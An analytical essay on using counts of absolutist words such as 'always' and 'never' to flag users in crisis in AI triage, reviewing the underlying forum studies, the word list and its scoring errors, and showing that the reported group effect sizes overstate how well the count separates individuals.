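# Absolutist and all-or-nothing language as a sign of crisis in AI triage

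## Absolutist thinking and the idea of using it for triage

*In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) compared internet forums and found that people who are depressed or thinking about suicide tend to use absolutist words, such as "always", "nothing" and "completely", more than other people do. These words express a totality, of amount or of probability, without nuance. A computer can count them almost instantly and at almost no cost, so it is tempting to have an AI assistant keep a running count of them in what a user types, treat a high count as a sign of crisis, and change its behaviour accordingly.

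Two invented messages show the difficulty of relying on a count of absolutist words. One user writes: "Everyone completely loved the cake and now there's absolutely nothing left. I always forget to save myself a slice!" Another writes: "I feel fairly calm now that I've decided. The cat has a new home and I've paid the rent to the end of the month. My sister may be upset for a while, but I think she'll manage." Five of the first message's nineteen words are absolutist. The second message's thirty-eight words include none, and the writer hedges throughout ("fairly", "may", "I think"). Most people who read both would worry about the second user and ask what they had decided. An assistant that went by the count alone would offer a helpline to the first user and respond as normal to the second.

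A pair of invented examples shows only that absolutist wording can be a poor guide to danger. We need evidence to know how often it is. The expectation that the two would go together comes from the history of psychotherapy.

### Beck's distortions and Ellis's demands

The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s, after training as a psychoanalyst. Psychoanalytic theory held that depression was anger turned inward, so Beck looked for hidden hostility in his patients' dreams. He found less of it in depressed patients than in others, as Beck, Rush and colleagues recount in *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (2024). The depressed patients' dreams were about loss and defeat, the same themes they talked about when awake. He concluded that they held the beliefs they stated, and that a therapist should help them test those beliefs.

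Among other things, the therapist tests cognitive distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking that, according to the theory, sustain a bleak belief despite contrary evidence. Beck and colleagues list about ten, including all-or-nothing thinking, also called dichotomous thinking. This means sorting experience into two opposite categories, such as flawless and defective, when a scale would fit better. Beck and colleagues give the example "I am completely unlovable."

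The psychologist Albert Ellis, who presented his first paper on rational emotive behaviour therapy in 1956, gave absolutes a much bigger role. In *Emotional Disturbance and Its Treatment in a Nutshell*, Ellis (2021) explains that an activating event (A) and a belief (B) together produce an emotional consequence (C). Someone who fails at something and believes "I'd prefer to succeed" will feel disappointed, but someone who believes "I absolutely must" succeed will feel worse, because the demand leads them to believe that the failure is awful and unbearable, and that they are worthless and will always fail. The therapist disputes the demand until it becomes a preference again. Ruggiero, Spada and colleagues (2018), in *A Historical and Theoretical Review of Cognitive Behavioral Therapies*, describe the demand as the trigger in Ellis's model, without which the other irrational beliefs could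 not take effect.

So Ellis saw absolutist thinking as the root of emotional disturbance, while Beck treated it as one error among many. Al-Mosaiwi (2018) points out another difference in his doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Absolute Thinking on Wellbeing*: Ellis's school says almost nothing about whether a thought is positive or negative, whereas Beck's sees every distortion as biased towards the negative. Counting absolutist words follows Ellis here, even if unintentionally, because "I always ruin things" and "I always look forward to Sundays" get the same score. If the negative content does much of the harm, the count leaves out the more useful information.

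There is little evidence for Ellis's stronger claim. Al-Mosaiwi cites a 2004 review by MacInnes of 18 studies, which found only a small association between irrational beliefs and disturbed emotions and no support for the idea that demands are the root of the other irrational beliefs. Defenders of the therapy disputed this conclusion but conceded that the field needed better research. Counting absolutist words could still work as a marker even if the theory behind it were wrong, but the theory's fame is not evidence that it works.

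### "Completely" and "very"

Al-Mosaiwi argues that "absolute" and "extreme" mean different things, although researchers have often used them interchangeably. "Very tired" sits on a scale where someone could be more or less tired, while "completely exhausted" leaves no room above it. An extreme belief is far from what most people accept, but it can still be reasonable. Al-Mosaiwi gives the example of Galileo, whose astronomy was extreme for its day but not irrational. An absolute belief allows no alternative. When Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone asked five experts to sort a list of words, the experts mostly agreed on which were absolute but hardly at all on which were extreme, so absolute words are at least easier to identify.

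Al-Mosaiwi holds that absolute claims can be justified only if they are true by definition, such as that a square has four sides. This is defensible as a point about the limits of human knowledge, but it is not much help in interpreting ordinary talk. "I have never been to Peru" and "there's nothing in the fridge" are absolute statements that are usually just true, yet a word counter marks them the same way it marks "nothing will ever get better".

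Absolutist language is distinct from absolutist thinking, but there is a reasonable case for inferring one from the other. Absolutist words mostly serve a grammatical function, and people choose them with little conscious control. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone therefore treat them as implicit markers, which might reveal how someone is thinking even when that person doesn't want to discuss it. That would be valuable in crisis work, since many people hide how bad things are.

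However, absolutist words appear in examples of more than one distortion. Beck and colleagues illustrate jumping to conclusions with a sentence that begins "Everybody on the train", and overgeneralisation with "Things never turn out the way I want." Their example of labelling, "I'm a loser", contains no absolutist word, though it is as harsh a verdict as any on the list.

Absolutist words seem to be much more common than all-or-nothing thinking. *The Relationship between Depression Severity and Cognitive Errors* reports on 45 depressed patients in cognitive therapy, nearly all of them in their third session. Trained raters checked the transcripts for 15 kinds of cognitive error. The patients spoke about 3,365 words each and made about 11 errors, 94% of them negative. All-or-nothing thinking appeared about once every three sessions. Al-Mosaiwi estimates that absolutist words make up roughly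 1% of natural language, which would be about 34 words in a session of that length. The comparison is crude, because the two figures come from different people and one of them is based largely on writing. Still, even if each of the 11 errors accounted for one absolutist word, about two dozen would be left over as ordinary usage.

Across all 45 patients, there was no significant correlation between the total number of errors and scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire that measures the severity of depression. Among the half of the patients who made the most errors, the total did rise with severity (a correlation of 0.47). "Should" and "must" statements were slightly rarer in the more depressed patients (−0.27), the opposite of what one would expect from Ellis. That result deserves little weight, because testing 30 types of error will produce one or two such correlations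 by chance. Since everyone in the sample was depressed, the study cannot show how depressed people differ from people who are well. It also excluded anyone who needed hospital care because of suicide risk, the group a crisis detector is meant to find.

### From depression to death

"Depressed or suicidal" combines several conditions that triage has to distinguish. Depression is a mood disorder. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish not to wake up to hours of preoccupation every day. A plan adds some decision about how or when. An attempt is an act carried out with at least some intent to die, and most people who make one survive it. Many depressed people have no suicidal thoughts, most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, and some people who make an attempt were not depressed.

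A marker is a measurable feature that is more common in people with a condition than in others, whether or not it can identify individuals who have the condition. A marker of one of these states may not be a marker of the next. For example, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found that negative emotion words were less common on suicidal-ideation forums than on anxiety forums, although suicidal thoughts are the more serious problem. Absolutist words were more common on the suicidal-ideation forums. But those forums sample people who write about suicidal thoughts, and the study did not track who went on to plan or attempt suicide. Absolutist language might rise with despair and fall once a person has made a decision and feels calmer, in which case a count would be lowest when the danger was greatest. The message about the cat would fit that pattern.

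### Triage as a chain of five links

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need help. A nurse in an emergency department sees the patient in person, can ask questions, and can check again ten minutes later. An AI assistant has only the text of a conversation, which is often about something else. It may carry on, ask the user directly about suicide, show a helpline number, decline certain requests, or pass the conversation to a human if the service employs people for this. A gate is a rule that switches the assistant from one of these behaviours to another when a score passes a threshold.

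Using absolutist words for triage does good only if five conditions hold. First, people in crisis must think in absolutes more than other people do. Second, that thinking must show up as absolutist words in the messages they send. Third, a program must turn those words into a meaningful score. The usual score is the absolutist index, the percentage of words in a text that are absolutist, which can be misleading for short texts because a single "never" in a ten-word message gives an index of 10%. Fourth, there must be a threshold that separates people in crisis from everyone else well enough to be useful. Fifth, what the assistant does next must help the people who need it by more than it harms or annoys those it flags by mistake.

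Losses compound at each step of this chain. Suppose that 70% of people in crisis think in absolutes, that 70% of those show it in their messages, and that 70% of those pass the threshold. The gate would then catch only about 34% of people in crisis through the absolutist thinking it was designed to detect. Catching them would also help less if the gate gave them a helpline number they had already tried.

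Nobody designed the original research to support all this. *‘All-or-Nothing’ Thinking More Common in People with Anxiety, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation*, the Association for Psychological Science's news report on the forum study, lists as one limitation that the index "cannot be used as a diagnostic or clinical tool", because it only compares groups. That wording is the association's. The report then quotes a milder line from an article for general readers, *People with depression use language differently*, in which Al-Mosaiwi (2018) writes that one can use the language of depression "without actually being depressed". Near the top of the same article, he writes that the words "can help accurately predict" whether someone has the condition. The two statements are compatible, but a product team could easily remember only the more optimistic one. In the paper itself, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone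 say that they compared groups and did not follow individuals over time, which they leave to later research.

### From a difference between groups to a decision about one person

A few statistical terms describe how well a difference between groups can support a decision about an individual. In an imaginary population of 100 people, 10 are in crisis. That 10% is the base rate, or the share of the whole population in crisis. The absolutist index averages 2% among those 10 people and 1% among the other 90. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is one percentage point within each group.

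Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (2 − 1) / 1 = 1

This is a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology, but the groups still overlap a good deal. One way to measure the overlap is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random person in crisis scores higher than a random person who is not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the ten people in crisis with each of the ninety who are not gives 900 pairs. If the person in crisis scores higher in 684 of them, the AUROC is 684/900, or 0.76. A d of 1 implies the same AUROC when the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

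Now the assistant needs a threshold. If it flags everyone with an index above roughly 1.8%, the result looks something like this:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Left alone | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom the gate flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, or 80%. A lower threshold would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and a higher one would do the reverse. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in crisis, here 6 of 24, or 25%. In this example, three of every four users who see the helpline message do not need it, and four people who need it do not see it.

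The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, but Cohen's d and the AUROC do not, so a researcher can report impressive values for those two without knowing how many false alarms a gate would raise in use. Among 10,000 users of whom 100 are in crisis, a gate with the same 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 60 people who need help and 1,980 who do not, and its positive predictive value would drop from 25% to just under 3%.

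## How absolutist language is counted

Those calculations used the absolutist index without explaining how it is computed. The first step is to decide which words count as absolutist, and English has far more candidates than a list should include.

### The 19 words

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone brainstormed over 300 absolutist words, along with 200 non-absolutist ones that allow some nuance ("rather", "somewhat", "likely"). They tested the lists on a sample of forum posts and found that many of the words appeared too rarely to be useful, so they kept the 22 most common absolutist words and 43 non-absolutist ones. They call this cutoff mostly arbitrary, but they wanted enough words to give a representative percentage and few enough for experts to check.

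The experts were two clinical psychologists and three linguists, all at the University of Reading, where Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone worked too. Al-Mosaiwi reprints their rating sheet in his thesis. It defines absolute words as having no nuance, links them to "black and white thinking", and allows more than one category per word. A majority of the five decided each case. They rejected "anything", "need" and "needed", which left 19 words:

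absolutely, all, always, complete, completely, constant, constantly, definitely, entire, ever, every, everyone, everything, full, must, never, nothing, totally, whole

The experts agreed with each other 96% of the time, and with the researchers' own sorting between 83% and 94% of the time. Agreement was high, but the task was fairly easy because the sheet showed each word without a sentence around it. The ratings confirm that "never" has an absolute meaning, but not that people who write it are thinking in absolutes. Researchers who use the list may miss this distinction. *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries*, for example, catalogues ready-made word lists and describes this one as a dictionary that "measures absolutist thinking".

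Choosing words by frequency also left out "forever", "nobody", "impossible" and "entirely", which are absolutist in any ordinary sense. The list has no swear words either, though Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found that these followed a similar pattern across the forums. They suggest that some distressed people use a swear word where others would write "completely".

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone also tested whether the words belong together, using factor analysis, which groups items that rise and fall together. If all 19 words reflect one way of thinking, texts with a lot of "always" should also have a lot of "nothing" and "completely". Seven words clearly passed: "everything", "ever", "always", "nothing", "never", "completely" and "every". So did "anything", which the experts had rejected, and "really", which only one of the five had called absolute. "Definitely" was grouped with hedging words like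 "somewhat" and "might".

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone then tested the seven words that best fitted the group: "anything", "really" and five from the dictionary ("everything", "ever", "always", "nothing" and "never"). A model in which these words measure a single thing fitted the data adequately, but adding more words pushed the fit below the usual standard. So there is some evidence that five to seven of the 19 words measure a single thing, and much less for the rest, which include the very common word "all". Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to have used each word's frequency in each forum, which would mean 65 words and only 35 forums. Some of those forums were also for depressed people and others weren't, so words that depressed people use more would tend to rise and fall together, even if they had nothing else in common.

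### Subtracting the false hits

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone did their counting with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that compares each word of a text with a dictionary and gives the matches as a percentage of all the words. They noticed that some matches were plainly wrong. "Not completely" contains an absolutist word but rejects the absolute. "Almost completely" qualifies it, and "hello everyone" is only a greeting. They therefore made a second list of phrases like these and subtracted its score from the first. If A is the number of absolutist words in a text, F the number of false-hit phrases and N the total number of words, then:

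absolutist index = 100 × (A − F) / N

The thesis lists just over 60 of these phrases. Most put "not" or "almost" in front of a word from the dictionary. The others include "thanks all", "all in all", "full time", "probably nothing" and expressions of frequency such as "every two" and "every few".

The list catches the most common errors but leaves out many similar phrases. It includes "not always" but not "isn't always" or "nearly always". It has no entries for "ever" or "must", so "hardly ever" counts as absolutist, as does the "must" in "you must be tired". The list can also make a score less accurate. It includes "not entire*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, so it matches "not entirely". But "entirely" isn't one of the 19 absolutist words. Applying both lists exactly as printed would therefore give "I'm not entirely sure" an index of −25%, because a point is subtracted for "not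 entirely" although none was added for "entirely".

In short phrases, the index can be higher for someone who says they are fine than for someone who says they are in trouble. "I'm all right" has an index of 33% because one of its three words, "all", is absolutist. The index for "I'm not all right" is zero, since "not all" cancels the hit.

### One message scored by hand

Here is an invented message of exactly 60 words:

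"Hi everyone. I work full time and every few weeks I get a day when nothing feels worth doing. I'm not completely hopeless, and not all of it is bad. But I always end up letting my whole family down, and I never seem to learn from it. My brother has never been like this. Does it ever get easier?"

It contains 11 absolutist words, five of them in phrases on the false-hit list.

| Word | Where it appears | Subtracted? |
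|---|---|---|
| everyone | "Hi everyone" | Yes |
| full | "full time" | Yes |
| every | "every few weeks" | Yes |
| nothing | "nothing feels worth doing" | No |
| completely | "not completely hopeless" | Yes |
| all | "not all of it is bad" | Yes |
| always | "always end up letting" | No |
| whole | "my whole family" | No |
| never | "never seem to learn" | No |
| never | "has never been like this" | No |
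| ever | "Does it ever get easier" | No |

The subtraction lowers the index from 18.3% (100 × 11 / 60) to 10% (100 × (11 − 5) / 60).

All five subtractions are sensible here. Of the six hits that remain, a careful reader would probably worry about three: nothing feels worth doing, the writer always lets people down, and the writer never learns. "My whole family" only describes how many people are meant. The sentence about the brother may simply be true. Someone who asks "Does it ever get easier?" hasn't ruled out that it does. Counting only the three worrying hits would give an index of 5%.

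The same 60 words therefore score 18.3%, 10% or 5%, depending on how closely someone reads them. All three figures are far above the 1% or so that Al-Mosaiwi estimates for ordinary language, partly because the message is so short that each counted word adds 1.7 percentage points. The subtraction would remove none of the five absolutist words in the cheerful message about the cake.

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone knew that their word list would still produce some false hits, and they say they assume these are spread equally between groups. That is reasonable for comparing forums. If idle uses of "all" add 0.3 points to the average of every forum, the difference between two forums stays the same. But the assumption doesn't help an assistant that scores a person one message at a time, because one message may contain four idle uses and the next may contain none.

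### Certainty, certitude and all-or-none

Of LIWC's 73 built-in dictionaries, the one for certainty was the closest to the absolutist list. The two overlap, but Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone point out that the certainty dictionary lacks "nothing" and includes "frankly", which expresses candour rather than totality. It also contains words that imply a judgement, such as "perfect", whereas they wanted neutral words. Certainty words showed the same pattern across the forums as absolutist words, but less sharply. The groups still differed in absolutist words after Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone adjusted for certainty words, negative emotion words and pronouns, so the new list seems to measure something that the older categories don't.

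The 2022 version, LIWC-22, categorizes these words differently. Its all-or-none category covers words such as "all", "no", "never" and "always", while its certitude category covers words such as "really", "actually" and "of course". Certitude has more to do with how firmly someone asserts something, so "I really think I'm getting better" would register as certitude though it contains no absolutist word. All-or-none is much closer to the absolutist dictionary, but it counts "no", which the dictionary leaves out. "No thanks, no sugar" therefore scores 50% for all-or-none and zero on the absolutist index.

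Percentages from studies that use these different lists aren't interchangeable, even though the studies can all seem to be about "absolutist language". A threshold tuned on the 19 words would be meaningless for LIWC-22's all-or-none score.

The basic weakness of all these lists is that the program matches words without interpreting them. LIWC's developers admit on its *How It Works* page that it is "a relatively crude instrument", which counts "mad" as an anger word even in "he's mad for her". They add that this is seldom a problem, because the method is probabilistic. But in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant looked at its use in forensic and security work, such as the analysis of extremist texts, and concluded that analysts can't depend on its accuracy or use it without considerable manual checking. The checking removes much of the point of using a fast program.

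The two views can be reconciled, because a method that is good enough for comparing groups can still be unfit for decisions about one author, which forensic work and crisis triage both involve.

### What else raises the count

A study of online reviews in Al-Mosaiwi's thesis suggests that happy people do not use fewer absolutist words, which is evidence against treating these words as a sign of distress in particular. He collected reviews of 18 films on IMDb, 18 tourist attractions on TripAdvisor and 18 products on Amazon. For each one, he pooled reviews with the same star rating, aiming for 15,000 words per pool. He labelled the lowest and highest ratings "absolute" and everything in between "moderate", and converted IMDb's ten-point scale to the five stars used by the other sites.

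He then trained a program to tell absolute pools from moderate ones. It could use only exclamation marks and function words, which are grammatical words such as "but" and "my" that carry little content. Eleven of the features it selected were more common in absolute reviews, including "ever", "never", "anyone", "can't" and the exclamation mark. Together they made up this share of the text:

| Star rating | Share of text |
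|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07% |
| 2 | 1.39% |
| 3 | 1.46% |
| 4 | 1.30% |
| 5 | 2.12% |

One-star and five-star reviews didn't differ significantly in their use of absolutist language, but both differed from all the ratings in between. Very satisfied customers seem to write in much the same absolute style as very dissatisfied ones.

These percentages aren't scores on the 19-word dictionary, although Al-Mosaiwi reports that the dictionary also correlated strongly with absolute ratings. He chose the eleven features because they separated the ends of the scale from the middle, which partly guaranteed the U-shape. The better evidence comes from pools of reviews that he held back from training. With 31 features, the program labelled over 90% of these pools correctly, compared with about 70% if it had called every pool "moderate". But each pool held thousands of words by many people, so the result doesn't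 measure how well the program would do on a single review.

The most useful features in the review study were "but", "seem" and exclamation marks. "But" and "seem" are signs of moderation or doubt, which the absolutist index doesn't count. Surprisingly, "certain" was more common in moderate reviews, because people used it in phrases like "certain aspects". The eleven absolute features also differed in frequency between the three websites, so a threshold that suited one setting could be wrong for another.

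Instructions to AI assistants are an additional problem for these counts. "You must always cite sources and never use bullet points" is a calm request with an index of 30%. The counts also include idioms such as "after all", "never mind", "full stop" and "once and for all", and ordinary phrases such as "complete the form" and "whole milk". Sarcasm scores the same as sincerity, so "absolutely" counts in "I absolutely love being on hold" even though the speaker means the opposite.

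Many absolute statements are factual. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) reprints part of a letter from a woman in Bangladesh who had spent four years in an abusive marriage. The extract has four absolutist words in about 78, an index of roughly 5%. She is "always" being told that she is good for "nothing" and should kill herself. She has "never" done what her husband accuses her of, and she can't tolerate "all" that any more. The "nothing" is part of an idiom used by the people insulting her, and the "never" is part of a denial that may well be true. None of the four words shows that her own thinking is distorted, but that doesn't mean she is safe. Her letter is alarming because of what is happening to her and what people are telling her to do, which a reader can see without counting words.

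### Labelling the thought instead of the word

A program that considers the whole sentence might avoid many of these errors. Researchers have tried two main ways to build one. The older way is to train a classifier. People label the cognitive distortions they see in a collection of texts, a program learns to predict those labels, and the researchers test it on texts it wasn't trained on. The newer way is to give a large language model a list of distortions and ask which ones a text contains. Counting phrases typical of distorted thinking takes fewer resources than either method and is a compromise between them and counting single words.

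Either way, researchers need human judgements to check the program against, and people often disagree about distortions. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If P is the share of cases on which they agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for a rare label. Suppose two people each mark 5% of sentences at random as all-or-nothing thinking. They will agree on 90.5% of the sentences, nearly always because neither marked the sentence. Their kappa will be zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

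Sharma and colleagues used a standard collection of 2,530 letters to therapists, which earlier researchers had labelled for ten types of distortion. Each letter had one main distortion or none, and some had a second. Two annotators both labelled about a third of the letters and agreed on 33.7% of those, before any correction for chance. This makes the labels a shaky basis for judging a classifier, because a program that matched one annotator perfectly would still disagree with the other on most of those letters.

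So Sharma and colleagues tested whether language models could label the letters more consistently. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, label each letter five times under each combination of instructions and randomness setting. They measured agreement between runs using a version of kappa for more than two raters. At its most consistent, GPT-4 averaged 0.78 across all labels. For all-or-nothing thinking, agreement ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-4, depending on the instructions and randomness setting.

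The instructions also changed how much all-or-nothing thinking the models found. When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the main distortion and at most one other, it labelled 4.1% of the letters as all-or-nothing thinking. When they let it list any number of distortions, the figure rose to 15.0%. With GPT-4o, the same change raised the figure from 1.3% to 9.8%. The results may be consistent, since all-or-nothing thinking could often be the third most obvious distortion in a letter. But a company that flagged people based on these labels could multiply the number flagged by rewording one paragraph of instructions.

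Consistent labels can still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues checked this by showing three people with psychology training 101 letters on which GPT-4 and the original annotators had disagreed, without revealing which label came from which source. The three split about evenly between the sources. They also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.20, and one of them rejected both labels for 45% of the letters. Agreement would probably be higher on letters that weren't disputed. Both models are also old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a better model can't settle which label is right when the experts don't know.

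The disagreement may come partly from the letters. Sharma and colleagues noticed that many letters describe events and feelings without stating the thoughts behind them. A therapist would ask about those thoughts before naming a distortion, and an assistant could too, but a classifier that reads the user's messages in the background can't.

The trained classifiers were better at detecting whether a letter contained any distortion than at identifying the main one. Sharma and colleagues scored them with F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms and equals 1 when it makes no errors. A classifier trained and tested on the human labels scored between 0.77 and 0.81 at telling letters with any distortion from letters with none. Random guessing also scores quite well on this task, so that result is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. For identifying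 the main distortion, the score was just under 0.4, about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect.

Classifiers trained on the language models' labels scored higher at identifying the main distortion, from 0.48 to 0.60. But Sharma and colleagues tested them against labels from the same models, so the improvement mainly shows that a language model's labels are easier to reproduce than those of two people who disagree. None of these scores is for all-or-nothing thinking alone.

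Human annotators can agree much more closely than they did on the therapist letters. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for the type of distortion in emotional support conversations, which is respectable for this kind of judgement. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the texts and measures differ. The same annotators agreed even more closely on how much risk the person seemed to be in, with a kappa of 0.85.

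The annotators' agreement about risk doesn't prove they were right about who was in danger. But if people agree more easily on whether someone seems at risk than on which distortion that person is showing, it is odd to build a crisis detector that looks for the distortion first. Developers could instead ask a model that can interpret a whole conversation to assess the risk directly.

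## How far depressed and anxious people differ from others

Most of the interest in absolutist words goes back to Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's study of over 6,400 members of 63 English-language forums. The difference it found between individual members is much smaller than the published effect sizes suggest, which matters because triage assesses individuals.

### The forum study

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found the forums through Google searches such as "asthma forums" and chose popular ones with active moderators. They aimed to collect 30,000 words from each forum. Seven forums were too small for that, but all had at least 10,000. They used only posts that opened a discussion. Each post had to contain at least 100 words of continuous prose, and its author had to belong to the group in question, so a mother's post about her depressed son would not have counted. They combined multiple posts by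 the same member into one text.

Seven of the control forums were general, including Mumsnet, a pensioners' forum, a student forum and two for men. The rest were for people with asthma, diabetes or cancer, which let Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone check whether being ill was enough to raise the index. The index did not differ significantly between the general, asthma, diabetes and cancer groups, so the researchers merged them into a single control group.

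| Forums | Number of forums | Members | Mean index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19 | 2,373 | 0.97% | 0.85 |
| Anxiety | 6 | 597 | 1.45% | 0.97 |
| Depression | 6 | 529 | 1.45% | 1.00 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 4 | 326 | 1.47% | 1.01 |
| Eating disorders | 5 | 547 | 1.25% | 0.95 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 6 | 534 | 1.13% | 0.83 |
| Schizophrenia | 6 | 591 | 1.14% | 0.86 |

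The table leaves out the forums for people recovering from depression. It also leaves out the forums about suicidal thoughts, which had a higher index than any in the table.

Members of depression forums used about 50% more absolutist words than members of control forums. The gap was 0.48 percentage points, or roughly one extra absolutist word in every 200. The averages for anxiety and depression were the same, so absolutist word use doesn't help tell the two apart.

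### Why an effect size of 3 shrinks to about 0.5

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report a Cohen's d of 3.24 for anxiety forums and 3.14 for depression forums, each compared with controls. Both are far above 0.8, which psychologists usually call a large effect. If individual members differed by 3.14 standard deviations, a random member of a depression forum would have a higher index than a random control member 99% of the time, and a gate based on the index would hardly ever be wrong.

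The means and standard deviations in the table don't support that. For depression forums against controls, they give:

d = (1.45 − 0.97) / √((0.85² + 1.00²) / 2) = 0.48 / 0.93 = 0.52

Weighting the standard deviations by the size of each group raises this slightly, to 0.55. The results for anxiety are almost identical. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, the AUROC would be:

AUROC = Φ((1.45 − 0.97) / √(0.85² + 1.00²)) = Φ(0.37) = 0.64

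Φ(0.37) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point 0.37 standard deviations above its centre. The real scores don't follow bell curves, because nobody can score below zero and many people score close to it. The true AUROC may therefore be somewhat higher or lower, but it can't be anywhere near 0.99.

The published effect sizes seem to be based on counting each forum as a single case. A common formula for converting a test result into an effect size is d = 2t/√df, where t is the test statistic and df is the degrees of freedom, which here depend on the number of forums. For depression against controls, t was 8.48 and df was about 29, so d is 3.15, almost exactly the published figure.

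The forum effect is so large because of averaging. A depression forum in the study had about 88 members. If members' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the averages of groups of 88 will have a standard deviation of only about 0.11 points (1/√88), because high and low scorers largely cancel out. A gap of 0.48 points is about half the standard deviation of individual scores, but more than four times the standard deviation of group averages.

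So there is nothing wrong with a d of 3 as an answer to the question of how well the index tells a depression forum from a control forum. It would be an excellent way to work out which kind of website 30,000 words had come from. But an assistant has to make a decision about one person, and the difference is drastic:

| | If d were 3.14 | From members' scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.64 |
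| Depression forum members flagged, if the gate also flags 20% of controls | 99% | 41% |
| Depression forum members flagged, if the gate also flags 10% of controls | 97% | 27% |

The figures in both columns are based on normal distributions, which is a generous assumption. Even so, a gate that flags one in five members of ordinary forums would miss more than half of the members of depression forums.

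Other figures in the same paper also suggest that it contains two kinds of effect size. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone give a d of 0.37 for the difference between the recovery forums and the controls, which is close to what the members' scores imply. They then repeat the comparison leaving out one recovery forum at a time, to check that no single forum is responsible for the result, and report values between 1.88 and 2.30. Dropping one forum out of seven could hardly make the effect five times as large, so the second set of values must be on a different scale.

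Their test of whether absolutist words add anything to the older word categories supports the same conclusion. It analysed individual members, and its significant result (F = 20.6, with 3 and 3,860 degrees of freedom) implies that group membership accounted for only about 1.6% of the remaining variation between people's scores. With nearly 3,900 members, a very small difference can be highly statistically significant.

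An AUROC of 0.64 is hard to reconcile with the claim of accurate prediction in Al-Mosaiwi's article for general readers, which also appeared in Discover's *How to Spot the Language of Depression*. It is better than guessing and might be useful combined with other information, but on its own it is a weak basis for a decision about anyone.

### A style of thinking, or just distress?

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone ran a second study to test whether anyone who is miserable writes "never" and "nothing" more often, whatever their style of thinking. They compared forums for different mental health conditions. Earlier research had strongly linked absolutist thinking to borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, and to eating disorders. The two comparison conditions, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and schizophrenia, have weaker links to it.

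Negative emotion words were about equally common in the two pairs of forums, at 3.71% and 3.51% of all words. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone took this as a sign that members of both pairs were about equally distressed. If distress were what raised the absolutist index, it should have been similar in all four kinds of forum.

As predicted, the borderline forums had a clearly higher index than the PTSD and schizophrenia forums, with a d of about 0.36 for each comparison. The eating disorder forums were also predicted to score higher, but their index was only slightly higher than that of the schizophrenia forums (d = 0.12) and not significantly higher than that of the PTSD forums.

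The study also depends on negative emotion words being a good measure of distress, which is doubtful, because by that measure people on suicidal-ideation forums are less distressed than people on anxiety forums. Members of the borderline forums may simply have been in a worse state than members of the PTSD forums, and the count of negative words may have missed it. The result is some evidence for a style of thinking, but a study that asked people directly how distressed they were would be a much better test.

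For triage, the low scores matter as much as the high ones. People with cancer, PTSD or schizophrenia often have depression or anxiety as well, as Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone point out. Yet the cancer forums scored the same as the other controls, and the PTSD and schizophrenia forums scored significantly below the depression and anxiety forums. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's explanation is that these people have an obvious reason to feel terrible. Someone with a brain tumour can despair about it without thinking in absolutes, whereas depression without a clear cause may persist only if the person's thinking is distorted.

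That is speculative, but if it is right, a gate based on absolutist words would tend to miss people who are in despair because something terrible has happened to them.

### The same posts, one at a time

Du and Sun (2022), in *Linguistic features and psychological states*, reanalysed part of the same dataset. They scored each post separately and used only the general forums as controls, leaving out the asthma, diabetes and cancer forums. Absolutist words made up 1.07% of the general posts, 1.50% of the anxiety posts and 1.47% of the depression posts. Their standard deviations imply a d of about 0.4 for both conditions, a little lower than the figure for members and far below 3.

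They also trained five kinds of machine-learning algorithm on 60% of the posts and tested them on the rest. Using only the frequency of absolutist words, the best algorithm correctly sorted 65.8% of posts into "depression" or "general". About 65.5% of the posts were general, so a program that always answered "general" would have done almost as well. Two of the five algorithms seem to have done that. For anxiety, the best result was 62.7%, slightly worse than the 63.1% from always answering "general".

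When one group is much larger than the other, a weak marker can carry some information without improving accuracy. A post with many absolutist words may be more likely than the average post to come from a depression forum, but if it is still more likely to come from a general forum than a depression one, the best guess remains "general". This problem is more severe for a triage designer, because people in crisis are a far smaller share of an assistant's users than depression posts are of this dataset.

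Other features gave better results. For depression, classifiers using only pronouns ("I", "me", "my", "we", "our" and "us") labelled up to 74.7% of posts correctly, and those using sentiment and emotion scores labelled up to 76.7% correctly. Combining pronouns and sentiment raised the best result to 83.5%, but it fell to 78.9% when Du and Sun added absolutist words. For anxiety, adding absolutist words raised the best result from 85.9% to 86.3%.

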